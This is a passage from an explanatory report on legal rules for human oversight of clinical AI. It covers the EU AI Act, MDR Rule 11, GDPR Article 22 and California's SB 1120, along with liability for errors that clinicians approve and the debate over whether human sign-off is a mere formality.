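These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each medical output. Its only approval requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as face matching, where two people must normally confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it.

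A closed-loop insulin system could therefore comply if the patient can see what it is doing and take over. Providing a safe state is harder, because an insulin pump can't safely stay stopped. When an AI clears mammograms on its own, a radiologist may have the power to reverse a normal result, but she will hardly ever use it if nobody shows her the scan. It is unclear whether this would count as effective oversight.

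Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system have their own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A doctor with sixty drafts to approve in an afternoon could argue that she lacks this support, but the Act sets no minimum time per case.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

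| System | Date from which the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| AI medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028, a year later than planned |
| AI in the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as ranking emergency calls | 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned |
| High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly, or by 2 August 2030 if they are for use by public authorities |

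The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. During the negotiations, lawmakers considered removing devices from the Act's main high-risk regime but decided against it, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

A December 2025 proposal to revise the EU's device laws would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Several governments support this, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), and the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. Device makers could therefore face a different set of oversight rules before the AI Act's Article 14 applies to them.

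### Rule 11 and the risk class of software

The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it. Whether it does depends on the device's class under the Medical Device Regulation. The classes are I (lowest risk), IIa, IIb and III (highest risk). Manufacturers generally certify class I devices themselves.

Rule 11 of that regulation sets the class for software. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that software informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The class depends on how severe the harm could be, not on who acts. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that almost no medical device software falls in class I, so even software that only makes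 suggestions usually needs outside assessment.

Drug-interaction warnings show how much EU law differs from American law. The FDA lists them among the functions that can be exempt. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Snitem and Philips France* that software that checks a patient's data for interactions or excessive doses may be a medical device.

The December 2025 proposal would bring Rule 11 closer to the levels of initiative by distinguishing software that "informs" clinical management from software that "drives" it. COCIR, the trade association for makers of medical imaging and health software, objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) that manufacturers could simply describe their products as informing clinical management. It would prefer to base the class on whether a health professional oversees the output. For software used in critical conditions,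 oversight would lower the class from III to IIa.

COCIR suggests sensible questions for judging oversight, such as whether a qualified professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and whether the review is "clinically meaningful rather than merely formal". But its proposed rule has the same weakness it criticises, because the class would depend on how the output is "intended to be used", which the manufacturer also states. Lowering the class by two steps would also be hard to justify if reviewers miss as many errors as the physicians who checked drafted messages did.

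Khan and Saeed would instead judge software by how much it can be expected to influence decisions about individual patients, whatever its maker calls it. A program that moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's list could then be a regulated device even if it is labelled advisory. This test seems closer to how clinicians behave, though manufacturers would be less certain of a product's class when they start developing it.

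### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives patients the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions exist, for instance when the patient gives explicit consent, but the conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data. Even when an exception applies, patients are entitled to safeguards, which usually include the right to have a person step in and to contest the decision.

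If an AI cleared a woman's mammogram with no human reader, the decision would be solely automated and probably significant enough for the right in Article 22 to apply. The right is much less likely to apply in Copenhagen, where a radiologist reads every low-risk scan.

An organisation can't avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. In guidelines endorsed in 2018, European data protection authorities said that oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, producing a medical risk score that doctors almost always follow might count as an automated decision, although it is uncertain how far courts would extend the ruling to medicine.

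### California's rule on insurers' denials

Some laws reserve a particular decision for humans. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) does this for health insurers' decisions about whether a treatment is medically necessary. Insurers often make these decisions in advance and refuse to pay if they think the treatment isn't necessary.

The law forbids insurers to let AI or any other software refuse, delay or change a patient's care for reasons that rest wholly or partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. They must do so "by reviewing and considering" the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

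Insurers may still use AI to help, but the AI can't base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators must be able to inspect it. When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the patient's provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A wilful violation by a health care service plan, the main kind of insurer the law covers, is a crime.

The law is less clear on whether an AI may approve a request on its own. The ban mentions only denying, delaying and modifying, but the next sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for professionals. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) calls the law "both prescriptive and vague" and notes that it goes further than federal guidance for private Medicare plans, which lets insurers use AI to help make these decisions as long as humans take part.

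A ban that covers only refusals makes sense for insurance, where a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. It would protect patients less well in prescribing. Utah's pilot also sends cases the AI won't approve to a physician, but a wrong approval there can give the patient a harmful drug.

### Whether a routine click counts

The table covers a case in which a doctor approves an AI's output with one click without reading it. The answers are interpretations, since courts have hardly begun to apply these rules to clinical AI.

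| Rule | What the human must do, or be able to do | Is an unread click enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US decision-support exemption | Be able to review the basis of the recommendation | Probably, because the criterion concerns the software |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system, with enough competence and support | Perhaps in one case, but regular unread clicks would suggest that oversight isn't effective |
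| GDPR, Article 22 | Have a real influence on the decision | No |
| California's SB 1120 | Review and consider the request, the history and the circumstances | No |

The harder problem is proving that a doctor actually reviewed the case. The recorded sign-off looks the same whether she spent two minutes on it or two seconds. A regulator could ask how long she had the case open, whether she looked at the patient's record and how often she changes the AI's output, but each of these measures can mislead. A quick approval may be right for a simple case, and an edit doesn't prove careful review, as the planted-error experiment showed. A low rate of changes could mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking.

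### Who is liable for an approved error

General liability law, not the rules on oversight, mostly settles who has to compensate an injured patient. This law varies by country and, in the United States, by state. Three parties may be liable.

The clinician who approves an AI's error is usually the most exposed to liability. She is negligent if a reasonably careful colleague would have caught the error, and the AI's recommendation alone is not a defense. But if a careful colleague would have approved it too, the patient's claim against her may fail.

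Her employer is often liable for her negligence as well. A hospital may be negligent in its own right, for example if it installs unsuitable software or gives staff no time to check the output.

The manufacturer may be liable if the product was defective. American courts have not always treated software as a product, and a manufacturer can argue that the doctor was supposed to use her own judgement. In the EU, a revised product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients who claim under the directive must generally prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

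Suppose a hospital stops a patient's blood-pressure tablets because they are harming the patient's kidneys. Software later drafts a renewal, the doctor approves it with a click, and the patient is injured. If the doctor had heard about the change by phone, the case against her is strong. If the discharge letter was in the record but the software failed to read it, the manufacturer may share the blame. If the letter never arrived because the clinic's systems were badly connected, the clinic may bear most of the blame. The doctor's name is on the order in all three cases, so the patient's lawyer is likely to start with her.

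### The dispute over human oversight

Defenders of human oversight argue that it catches errors and keeps responsibility clear. COCIR points out that software usually harms patients indirectly, through what someone does with its output, so a professional who reviews the output first has a chance to prevent the harm. The telephone number that Californian insurers must provide makes responsibility clear, because the patient's doctor can call a particular person and argue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) warned that, without human-centred oversight, AI's hidden biases could have catastrophic effects in healthcare.

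Critics reply that human oversight is often only a formality. In a June 2026 Lancet comment, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and the way institutions work reduce many reviews to cursory approvals (summarised in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). They say the law then holds individual clinicians responsible, while the organisations that designed the software and set the workload get little attention. They consider it "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" to assume that a human is always available in many poorer countries, where clinicians see very large numbers of patients.

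Abulibdeh and colleagues also argue that a single reviewer can't see some of the harm. Suppose an insurer's AI wrongly recommends refusing 6% of requests from one group of patients and 3% from another. A physician who reviews one request at a time may find each refusal plausible, because the difference shows only in the totals. This is a strong objection to relying on sign-off to prevent bias, which was the Californian committee's worry. The state's law partly addresses this problem by requiring insurers to review their tools' performance periodically and open the tools to audits.

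The shortage of staff is a strong objection to requiring a physician to approve every output, since most patients at the Nairobi clinics never see a physician. It is a weaker objection at the "AI suggests, human acts" level, because the clinical officer is already with the patient and the software adds a second opinion. Where there is no clinician at all, requiring a human may leave the patient without care.

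The defenders' remedy is to make the review more than a formality. Article 26 points in this direction by requiring competence, training, authority and support, as do COCIR's questions about whether the professional can reject the output. The weakness is the staff time this takes. If a proper review takes three minutes, sixty drafts take three hours, and a clinic that bought the software to save time has little reason to pay staff for those hours unless the law requires it.

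Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat the AI as one input among several in their deliberations, that communities have the power to suspend harmful systems, and that liability shift from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the software. Deliberation also takes time, so the shortage they describe would hinder the first proposal. A power of suspension could stop a system that treats one group badly, but it would come too late for the patients whose poor treatment revealed the problem.

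Shifting liability to the hospital looks the most promising, because a hospital can hire more reviewers, reduce the number of drafts or buy better software, while a doctor with a full inbox can do none of these. Clinicians might check less carefully if they no longer risked being sued, so the law could keep a doctor liable for ignoring something she knew, such as the phone call about the patient's kidneys, and make the hospital liable for errors she had no realistic time to find.
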